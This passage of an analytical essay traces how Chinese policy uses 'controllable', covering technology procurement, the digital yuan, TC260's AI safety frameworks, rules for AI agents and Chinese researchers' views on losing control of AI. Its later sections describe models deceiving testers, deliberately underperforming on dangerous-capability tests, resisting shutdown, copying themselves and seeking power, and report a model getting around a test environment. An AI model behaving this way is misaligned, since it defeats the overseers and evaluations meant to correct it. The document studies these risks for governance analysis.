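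Foreign suppliers could leave backdoors or stop delivering, and in its 2006 strategy for information technology the government identified excessive reliance on imports as a risk. From 2007, operators of important information systems had to buy their security products from Chinese-owned suppliers that held Chinese rights to the core technology.

"Indigenous and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) was in national policy by February 2009, when the State Council approved a plan to support the electronics industry during the financial crisis. One of the plan's aims was an indigenous and controllable integrated circuit industry. "Secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) was in national policy by September 2014, when the banking regulator used it in the title of a set of guidelines. There is no firm date for the first use of either phrase, but engineers and officials had probably used both for some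 time before they entered policy.

Documents about American surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to appear in June 2013, three months after Xi became president. They showed, in Lee's words, "extensive compromise of Chinese networks", partly through the cooperation of American technology companies. Officials who had worried about backdoors in principle now had documents describing how American agencies got into foreign systems.

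Lee lists the consequences. In early 2014 the leadership set up a central body for cybersecurity and information technology, led by Xi, with the Cyberspace Administration of China as its office. It also raised security to the same rank as development and put more effort into replacing foreign processors and operating systems. In April Xi announced a "holistic" view of national security that covered eleven fields, from the military to information and ecology, and buying a database was now a question of national security.

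Under the 2014 banking guidelines, banks were to increase their use of "secure and controllable" technology by at least 15 percentage points a year from 2015, to reach 75 per cent in 2019. More detailed rules required some suppliers to file their source code with the regulator. American and European companies protested that they would be shut out, and in April 2015 the regulator suspended the rules. In July 2015 the phrase nevertheless entered the National Security Law, which made secure and controllable core technology, infrastructure and data a national goal.

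Xi explained the thinking in a speech in April 2016, which *China as a “cyber great power”* (Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) translates at length. He said that foreign control of core technology was China's "biggest hidden danger", and that a company relying on foreign components was "like building a house on someone else's foundation". China could import some technologies if they were "safe and controllable", but had to develop others alone. In October he told the Politburo to speed up replacement with "indigenous and controllable" products to build a "secure and controllable" technology system, which made Chinese ownership a means to security.

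Doshi and colleagues also point to a double standard. Chinese leaders warned audiences at home about foreign equipment, while Chinese diplomats dismissed American fears about Huawei as a "lame excuse". The two governments feared much the same thing, and nobody attributes the American fear to cybernetics.

### What regulators meant by the word

The Cybersecurity Law of November 2016 avoids *anquan kekong*, which had become a trade dispute in itself. It promotes "secure and trustworthy" products instead. But it also requires a national security review when operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, buy technology that might affect national security. The Cyberspace Administration's trial rules for these reviews took effect in June 2017 and restored the older word. Reviewers were to examine a product's "security and controllability", and the rules listed the risks this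 covered:

- flaws in the product itself, and the chance that someone could illegally control it, interfere with it or interrupt it
- weaknesses in how the supplier makes, tests, delivers and supports it
- illegal collection of users' data by the supplier
- exploitation of users' dependence by the supplier

The cart on a frictionless track shows how much this differs from the engineers' definition. Suppose its supplier has hidden a second motor in it. The cart's acceleration is now u + w, where u is the operator's input and w is the supplier's. The rank test uses only A and B, which have not changed, so the cart is still controllable in the engineers' sense. But the operator's rule u = −p − 2v, which used to bring the cart to rest at zero, now brings it to rest a metre away if w is a constant one metre per second squared. Chinese regulators would call this cart uncontrollable because someone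 other than the operator can push it.

The test does detect the other feared outcome. If the supplier switches off the operator's motor from abroad, B becomes zero and the rank falls from 2 to 0. But the engineers' concept describes the cart only after the motor is off, while the reviewer wants to know beforehand who can switch it off.

The technology commentator Tie Liu proposes four tests of whether a processor is really indigenous and controllable, none of which measures how well it works. Its maker must have no direct foreign investment, and indirect foreign investors may hold no more than 20 per cent. The research team must be in China, since a foreign intelligence service could plant an agent or a backdoor in a laboratory abroad. The company must own its instruction set, the list of basic operations the chip can perform, or hold a long-term licence with the right to extend it. The company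 must also itself write the source code of the processor core. Tie complains that some companies put the label on chips that would fail these tests.

In May 2019 the Cyberspace Administration published draft permanent rules, the Cybersecurity Review Measures. Their stated purpose was to make critical infrastructure more "secure and controllable". DigiChina notes that the final version of April 2020 replaced this phrase with "supply chain security". In the list of things to review, the final version also replaced a product's controllability with its openness, transparency and diversity of sources.

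The wording may have changed partly because foreign companies had come to read "secure and controllable" as "Chinese". The new wording was also harder for Washington to criticise, because President Trump had signed an order on securing America's own technology supply chain in the month the draft appeared. It also described the danger more exactly, since the United States had just restricted sales to Huawei, and under both versions of the Measures reviewers had to consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade might interrupt supply. Washington tightened the restrictions twice in 2020. By August, Huanqiu reported, nobody without a special licence could supply Huawei with chips made using American software or technology.

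The older phrases remained in use elsewhere. In June 2025 state television described a new processor from Loongson, Hu Weiwu's company, as "indigenous and controllable", and Hu said it used no foreign licence or supply chain.

### Controllable anonymity

The central bank also uses the word where no foreigner is involved, in its principle of "controllable anonymity" (*kekong niming*, 可控匿名) for the digital yuan. The phrase sounds like a contradiction. Mu Changchun, who directed the bank's digital currency research, explained the principle in March 2021, and DigiChina gives the details.

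A wallet opened with only a phone number can spend up to 2,000 yuan at a time. To spend more, its holder must add information such as a photograph and an identity number. For example, a shopper could pay 300 yuan with a phone-number wallet and 5,000 yuan with a fully identified one.

| Who | What they can learn at 300 yuan | What they can learn at 5,000 yuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop | That it has received the money | Probably the same |
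| The central bank and the wallet's operator | The payment, but not the shopper's name | The payment and the identity behind the wallet |
| The phone company | The name behind the phone number, but not the payment | The same |
| The police | The name, if the central bank refers the wallet to them | The name |

The small payment is anonymous only because the central bank has the payment record and the phone company has the customer's name. Chinese phone companies have had to register customers' identity documents since 2010, and Mu said that data protection law prevents them from passing names to the central bank. But if the bank's analysis of payments suggests telephone fraud, the bank can refer the wallet to the police, who can get the name from the phone company. A shopper who split the 5,000 yuan into three smaller payments would stay under the limit, but might create a pattern that the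 analysis would detect.

The digital yuan gives shoppers some privacy from shops, more than a bank card does in an online purchase. It gives them much less privacy from the state, which decides when their anonymity ends. The bank's own English translation is "managed anonymity", which DigiChina finds less faithful to the Chinese. A control engineer might call most of what Mu describes "observability", because it concerns what the authorities can find out about payments.

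Mu justified the arrangement as a way to fight money laundering, tax evasion and corruption. He cited the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Action Task Force, which both warn against fully anonymous digital money. His reasoning comes from financial regulation, and a European central banker would recognise most of it.

### The missile industry and the domestic computer

People and institutions from Qian's tradition helped make Chinese technology "controllable". Loongson's processors go back to the 863 Programme, which Song Jian helped to lead. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a successor to Qian's missile academy, was early to build its own indigenous and controllable computer systems, which it then promoted to banks, telephone companies and government offices. Mu Sen of the corporation told Huanqiu in 2020 that it had helped more than thirty enterprises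 replace "IOE", the standard combination of IBM computers, Oracle databases and EMC storage. At one telephone company, twelve low-end Chinese processors took over the work of two Hewlett-Packard machines.

The computer scientist Ni Guangnan defended this approach in terms Qian would have liked, arguing that a well-designed system can coordinate hardware and software so closely that no single chip needs to be very good. The overall design department had taken much the same approach to missiles. But American internet companies had also been building their services from large numbers of cheap computers for years, simply to save money.

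The missile makers had a plainer reason to want domestic computers, since they could hardly trust American ones with weapons designs. That reason would have been just as strong if Qian had never written about feedback or society. The reasons for the banking quotas and the security reviews didn't depend on his writing either. By the summer of 2017, when the government published its national AI plan, the procurement rules already defined *kekong* without reference to cybernetics, so an official who needed a word for technology the state could rely on could take it from there.

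## Controllability in Chinese AI policy, 2017 to 2026

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 is mainly a plan for growth, with the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a few paragraphs on safety, it also calls for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way (*anquan, kekao, kekong*) and for regulation to keep AI within a safe and controllable range.

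Here *kekong* describes a risk. The drafters were concerned about changes in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and strain on the rules of international relations, but not about machines disobeying their operators. They told officials to watch the effect on jobs in the near term and on ethics in the long term.

### From a slogan to a right to stop the machine

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist. Xi repeated the three adjectives from the plan. He also called for China to hold the core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands, meaning free from foreign control, but did not use the word *kekong* for this. At a second session on AI, in April 2025, he used the word for both purposes. He called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which is a task for regulators,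 and for its basic hardware and software to be "indigenous and controllable", which is a task for chipmakers.

The first attempt to make controllability a property of AI systems themselves came in June 2019. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the public policy scholar Xue Lan, published eight governance principles, the fifth of which was "safe and controllable". The committee called for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, but did not say how to measure this. Under another principle, it asked for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI.

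The same committee was much more specific in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of September 2021. There, "controllable and trustworthy" meant that people could decide whether to accept an AI service, and could leave an interaction or halt the system at any time. The committee ended the paragraph on this term by asking everyone to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used the same formula in Shanghai five years later.

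In 2021 the formula resembled consumer protection, since the human in control was mainly the service's user. One of the rights became law a few months later, when rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to give users a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations. The committee seems to have assumed that a halted system would stay halted.

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements published by the American institute MIRI, quotes him. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements.

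Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main proposal to other governments on AI. It again calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but makes AI researchers and developers responsible for this and for making their systems more explainable and predictable. It also encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks, and opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and coercive measures, a reference to American export controls. The Initiative, which the later safety frameworks were written to implement, therefore reflected fears about both losing control of AI and depending on foreign suppliers.

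### Three safety frameworks in three years

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English version from a European standards office in China, the framework was meant to implement the Initiative. TC260 has published a new version every September since.

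Version 1.0 is the first Chinese framework of its kind to explicitly describe AI escaping human control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says TC260 could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

The document lists this scenario among the ethical risks of using AI, alongside discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. Its matching list of countermeasures includes effective emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. Such controls would help if a program in a power station went wrong, but not much in the scenario itself, because an AI that had copied itself to other computers would no longer depend on the one with the emergency switch.

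In version 2.0, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The leap makes the scenario harder to prepare for. A regulator who tests models once a year can keep up if their abilities grow by a fifth between tests, because each result is a fair guide to the next model. But if abilities multiply between tests, the last result is almost useless for judging the model now running.

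Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a fifth governance principle. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the change was a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. He overstates its novelty, because official texts had included the formula about human control since 2021. The new principle did change the reason for human control, connecting it to the survival of humanity rather than to a user's right to leave, as the 2021 norms had.

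| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Added, with reference to human survival | Kept, with AI agents as a leading concern |
| What might start it | Gradual progress in AI | A sudden leap in intelligence | AI that is already speeding up its own improvement |
| AI agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | A separate heading and an appendix |

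Officials did not all take loss of control equally seriously. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report that ranked risks partly by severity and likelihood. CAICT acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk discussion recorded in May 2026, a guest said that Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but had not decided what they thought about it.

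### Self-improvement and interruption in version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. In its preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves, with each improved AI helping to produce the next. TC260 adds that the speed and direction of this process might exceed what humans can anticipate and control.

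The speed matters because the committee revises its framework every twelve months. If the first new generation of models takes a year to build, and each generation helps its developers build the next in three-quarters of the time, the second would take nine months and the third just under seven. The fourth, fifth and sixth would take about five, four and three months, so all three could arrive between one September revision and the next. The preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" towards this trend, and contains no proposed limit on self-improvement or threshold at which developers should stop.

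In 2024, version 1.0 treated an AI obtaining outside resources on its own as a distant possibility. In 2026, TC260 listed the unauthorised acquisition of resources and system permissions among the safety risks of models, alongside hallucination (a model's invented facts). The same entry covers models that bypass safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 still classes escape from human control as a whole as a "secondary" risk, one that AI poses to society at large, but it now treats some of the steps towards it as faults for engineers to fix.

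Such behaviour threatens both the "operational controllability" of models and their "interruptibility". A system can have one without the other. Train passengers, for example, can pull the emergency brake but cannot choose the route. An AI system might instead follow every instruction except the one to stop, and its operator may not notice the fault until they need to stop it.

TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety tests. Suppose a regulator blocks the release of any model that can complete more than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model that can complete 40, but recognises the test and deliberately fails 25 of them, scores 15 and passes. The one-child policy had a similar problem when families hid births from the officials counting them. In both cases the regulator relies on a measurement that the model or family has an incentive to distort, and measuring more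 often does not remove the distortion.

Version 3.0's account of the risks does not describe a settled way to test for any of this. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told state television that regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed (央视新闻, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). All three are easier to test than whether a model is hiding its abilities.

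TC260 also acknowledges that anyone who downloads an open model can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy at once. Closed models, however, are hard for outsiders to audit, and users cannot adjust their rules. In control engineering terms, a developer keeps an input to every copy of a closed model but gives that input away when it releases an open one. Most of China's leading models are open, so the country's AI industry depends on releasing models that no one can centrally control afterwards.

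### Counting "controllable"

TC260 uses *kekong* less often in version 3.0 than the word's place in Chinese slogans might suggest. It appears four times from the contents page to the part of the risk classification that covers cyberattacks. These uses fall under the three policy senses as follows.

| Sense | Uses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine that obeys its operator | 1 | The "operational controllability" of models that ignore a shutdown command |
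| A risk kept within limits | 2 | Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment while "risks are controllable" |
| Technology free of foreign control | 0 | None |
| Slogan that could cover more than one sense | 1 | "Ensure safety and controllability", a guiding principle in the preface |

Four uses are too few to support a statistical argument, but none of them means freedom from foreign suppliers, which was the word's main meaning in technology policy before 2020. TC260 still addresses that subject, but under "supply chain security", the phrase also adopted in the 2020 procurement rules. Its complaint there about foreign export controls closely follows the wording of the 2023 Initiative.

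*Shikong*, "loss of control", now expresses much of what "controllability" once implied about disobedient machines, above all in the fifth principle. Officials can name the failure directly instead of inferring it from a demand for controllability.

### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or making purchases, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about version 3.0, the law professor Wen Yuheng explains why agents got their own heading. Earlier internet regulation dealt mostly with human behaviour that had moved online, but what agents do online can directly affect the physical world.

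TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups. First, an agent may have more permissions than it needs, or somebody may steal its credentials. Second, it may misunderstand what the user wants or choose a harmful route to a legitimate goal. Third, an attacker may tamper with the tools it uses. Fourth, false information may enter its memory and affect later decisions. In a separate passage on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system because doing so would help complete the task.

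The second of version 3.0's three appendices, by far the longest, is a framework for managing these risks. It follows a 90-page TC260 report on agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identifies eleven threats and deals mainly with practical problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Its remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene. AI Safety in China interprets these measures as a sign of "some concern" about loss of human control. This cautious reading is probably right, since a company would want such limits even on an agent that was merely unreliable.

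In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agencies ask developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Their list of security risks includes "operational loss of control", poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users are to keep the final say over decisions an agent makes on its own.

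Having the final say takes a lot of time if the user must approve every action. An office agent might take 2,000 small actions in a day, and checking them at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. If the user approves only the 20 actions that spend money or delete data, checking takes about three minutes, but the other 1,980 go ahead unchecked, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions need approval.

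Blocking has a similar difficulty. If an agent acts five times a second and an alarm takes a minute to reach a person who can respond, the agent will have acted 300 more times by then. The block therefore has to be automatic in many cases, and human control consists of rules that people wrote beforehand. The guidelines also mention recovery, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one computer to another may leave both copies incomplete.

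### Xi's speech and Chen Yixin's essay

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Most of the safeguards he listed, such as early warning and emergency response, were already in his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo. TC260 put them into the fifth principle of version 3.0 two months after the keynote.

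Specialists who commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* agree that safety has risen in importance, but give different reasons. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically, though he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. She doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. She points to an essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech, in which human control also includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. On that view, people could lose control by letting even a perfectly obedient machine make their decisions.

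Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offers a more practical explanation, which does not require any special Chinese idea of control. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as somebody else's problem. As Chinese companies approached the frontier, those dangers became China's problem, and it had more to gain from showing foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. The sequence of the frameworks fits this explanation well, because TC260's account of dangerous behaviour grew more detailed as models became more capable.

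Xi also supported open-source AI in the same speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, because open models are hard to govern once released. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its open model Kimi K3 at the time of the conference. In August the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

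Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a very different account of what needed controlling. His ministry handles foreign intelligence and domestic political security. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, he published an essay in a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. As Lee recounts, Chen sorted the risks of AI into six categories, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic recordings and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might spread fast enough to cause unrest.

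Reuters reports that Chen also warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, none of which would slow the development of AI.

By human control, Chen means control by the Party, mainly over what people see and believe. A model that obeyed its operator perfectly could still pose the danger he describes if the operator were a foreign intelligence service. In TC260's shutdown problem, by contrast, the operator is legitimate but the model does not obey.

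Lee treats Chen's essay as the clearest evidence that China's main debate is between control, favoured by the security ministry and the internet regulator, and speed, favoured by the economic planners and the industry ministry. The State Council wants smart devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who must meet such targets have little reason to delay an agent's release over concerns that its stop command might fail. Lee admits that the division is imperfect, and the frameworks show why, because the internet regulator also oversees the committee that has written the most about models that do not follow instructions.

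The order of Chen's list may reflect little more than his job, since a minister responsible for political security would naturally put it first. The essay is good evidence of what the security ministry cares about, but weaker evidence of what Xi or TC260 means by control.

### What companies must do and what they may ignore

Almost none of the texts about human control are legally binding. The 2017 plan directs the work of officials, the 2019 principles and 2021 norms are advice, and the 2023 Initiative is a diplomatic proposal. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 of the framework a governance "toolbox". Wen says version 3.0 is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it.

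The compulsory rules deal mainly with content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures that forbid, among other things, output that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A company whose service can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report the matter. The measures do not require models to obey a shutdown command. They encourage the use of "secure and trustworthy" chips and software, a phrase from the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, and do not use the term *kekong*.

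A technical document that TC260 issued in early 2024 shows how companies demonstrate compliance. The tester draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The tester then draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent. A model that refuses everything therefore fails the second test. The document was formally only a recommendation, but companies used it to prepare for the compulsory assessment, so guidance from TC260 can have force in practice without becoming law.

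These tests measure a kind of controllability, because they check whether a model's output stays within limits the authorities have set. They do not check whether the model can be trusted with a bank account or will stop when told. Lee finds that for most Chinese developers the pressing danger is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could damage their business long before any catastrophe.

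Other binding rules are narrow. For example, the regulator has banned AI partners for minors, and companies must label synthetic media. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an AI clause that mentions ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the clause sets no detailed duties but gives later rules a basis in statute. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of a general AI law. In August 2026 the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation.

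### Where Qian's name is missing

The 2017 plan, the 2019 principles, the 2021 norms, the 2023 Initiative and the first two frameworks do not mention Qian Xuesen or cybernetics, and none of them presents systems engineering as its method. The same is true of the preface, principles and account of risks in version 3.0. The omission is significant because Chinese officials readily invoke Qian. Hu Jintao praised his systems thinking to him in person, and naming him in an AI policy would have been safe and patriotic.

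新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, names two of the bodies that helped write it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the data and technology centre where Wang Zhiwei works. Both belong to the internet regulator, so their involvement does not suggest a link to the missile tradition either. The announcement does not name the other research institutes and companies, so somebody from an aerospace institute may have contributed.

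Chinese AI policy contains some traces of cybernetics and systems engineering. One heading in version 3.0 of the framework calls for better "top-level design" of AI safety governance, and the 2017 plan includes the hybrids of human and machine intelligence that Pan Yunhe had proposed. But the frameworks' method of correcting mistakes is called "agile governance", a term that has been in Chinese AI principles since 2019. The World Economic Forum had promoted it in 2018, borrowing it from software developers who release a product early and revise it often. The regulatory sandbox came from Britain's financial regulator, which opened one for new financial products in 2016.

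## Chinese researchers on losing control of AI, 2021 to 2026

Chinese AI policy documents do not name Qian, but his influence could still have reached them through the scientists who advise the government. One of them, Gao Wen, lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In 2021 he and six others co-wrote one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on machines that might escape human control.

### The 2021 paper on general AI

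*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle the full range of intelligent behaviour. Co-author Huang Tiejun had been writing about a machine "superbrain" since 2015 and has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, counts the paper among the first signs of a concern that surfaced among elite Chinese scientists from about 2020.

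Liu and colleagues worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which people design the first version of a machine, but the machine then rewrites the rules by which it develops until people no longer understand it. Early tests offer little reassurance, because a machine that can plan may obey while it is weak and stop obeying once it is strong. They call this the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

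They propose explicit rules on what the machine may do, constant monitoring of its behaviour, and an outside mechanism that interrupts any action that conflicts with human values. This is a feedback loop, but they take it from "trusted computing", a computer security approach that checks a program's behaviour as it runs, and they compare it to an immune system. They also want designers to choose the machine's motives before it surpasses them, and list four methods, again from Bostrom. Designers could write down rules or goals, limit the machine's ambitions, start with an agent that has decent motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the machine works out what is right.

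The paper isn't always coherent. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical essay on Huang and two other scientists, points out that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving a machine human values, then concedes that only a simulation of the entire brain would work. Liu and colleagues also recommend that AGI learn how to learn, but later say it should serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative.

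*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* lists 23 references. They include works by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, an American paper on "concrete problems in AI safety", Isaac Asimov's robot stories and four pieces by Huang himself, but nothing by Qian or Wiener. Liu and colleagues cite a Chinese article on intelligence from the perspective of systems theory for a remark on what distinguishes AGI from narrower AI, but do not use it in their account of control.

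A Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security and "indigenous and controllable" development funded the paper's research on losing control of AI, although the project was about dependence on foreign technology.

### Prominent scientists who warn, and some who doubt

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has given some of the bluntest warnings. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study).

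Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 principles and the 2021 ethical norms, has concentrated on institutions. He and Yao co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. In September 2024 they and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed a statement asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) places the statement at the start of a wider Chinese effort. In February 2025 China's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

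Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation, where Dai Ruwei also worked, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes his group's tests for the risks of advanced models. In March 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), he chaired a meeting on a report about governing such risks, with Xue among the advisers.

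The vocabulary of Zeng's group suggests a source other than Qian, though Zeng's place of work might suggest a connection to him. One of the group's laboratories is named for "superalignment", the term OpenAI used in 2023 for its research on controlling AI more intelligent than people. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), the Fudan University scholar Yang Qingfeng compares superalignment with "scientist AI", the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without acting in it. Yang considers superalignment more logically solid.

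Huang has been less consistent. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, but later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that BAAI has produced little safety research under either policy.

The essay also argues that such statements are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners, because most come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences. I find this convincing evidence that the scientists are sincere, though sincere scientists can still have little influence.

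Other Chinese researchers doubt that the danger is close enough to deserve much attention. The 2021 paper cites a 2018 article by Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist at Nanjing University, for the view that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a goal and advised against pursuing it. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because, according to AI Safety in China, it considered the event unlikely in the near term, though AI has recently advanced faster than such judgements tended to assume.

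In companies, the obstacle is more often indifference. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research subject. Several people told its researchers that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing.

### The AI-45° Law

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, has done more than most to turn these concerns into measurements. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States. In July 2024 he proposed what he calls the AI-45° Law, a recommendation that AI capability and safety advance at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

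In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that actual development runs well below the 45° line, on which safety keeps pace with capability, and call the result "crippled AI". They allow some deviation from the line, but say developers must never cross the "red line" into a region of high capability and low safety. A "yellow line" before it gives early warning, and a model that crosses the yellow line needs stricter testing and stronger safeguards.

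Capability and safety have no common unit of measurement. Suppose a developer's models progress from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take four, while the share of dangerous requests they refuse rises from 80 to 95 per cent. Capability has quadrupled and refusals have risen by less than a fifth, so the developer is far below the line. But failures to refuse have fallen from 20 to 5 per cent, which is also a fourfold improvement and would put the developer exactly on the line. The slogan is useful as a demand for more safety research, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular company has done enough.

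Yang and colleagues also divide safety techniques into three layers. In the first, developers train a model on examples of good answers. In the second, they intervene, for instance by correcting the model's outputs or altering its internal workings to see what changes. In the third, the model examines its own decisions and what would have happened had it chosen differently. The scheme follows the "ladder of causation" of the American computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from observing that two things occur together, to predicting the effect of an action, to reasoning about alternatives to what happened.

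The authors also say that their red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, and describe the yellow line as an extension of the American company Anthropic's policy for scaling up its models. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that METR, an American group that evaluates models, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech. The similarity may be a coincidence, but all of these ideas could have arisen without a Chinese engineering tradition.

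### Yellow and red lines in practice

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework that makes the lines more concrete. They start with an outcome they consider unacceptable, which defines the red line, and work back to the situations that could produce it, which define the yellow line. Each situation combines a capability, a source of threat and a setting, such as a model that can write attack software, a criminal who wants such software, and an open internet connection.

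For biological risks, Zhang and colleagues quote one of the framework's red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Evaluators are to use existing tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill to judge how close a model has come to this line. But even if a model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly, somebody still has to decide whether its help would let a novice do something they could not do otherwise.

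Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten foreign. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or release of models in the red zone.

| Area | What the tests look for | Result in July 2025 |
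| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers, writing working attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
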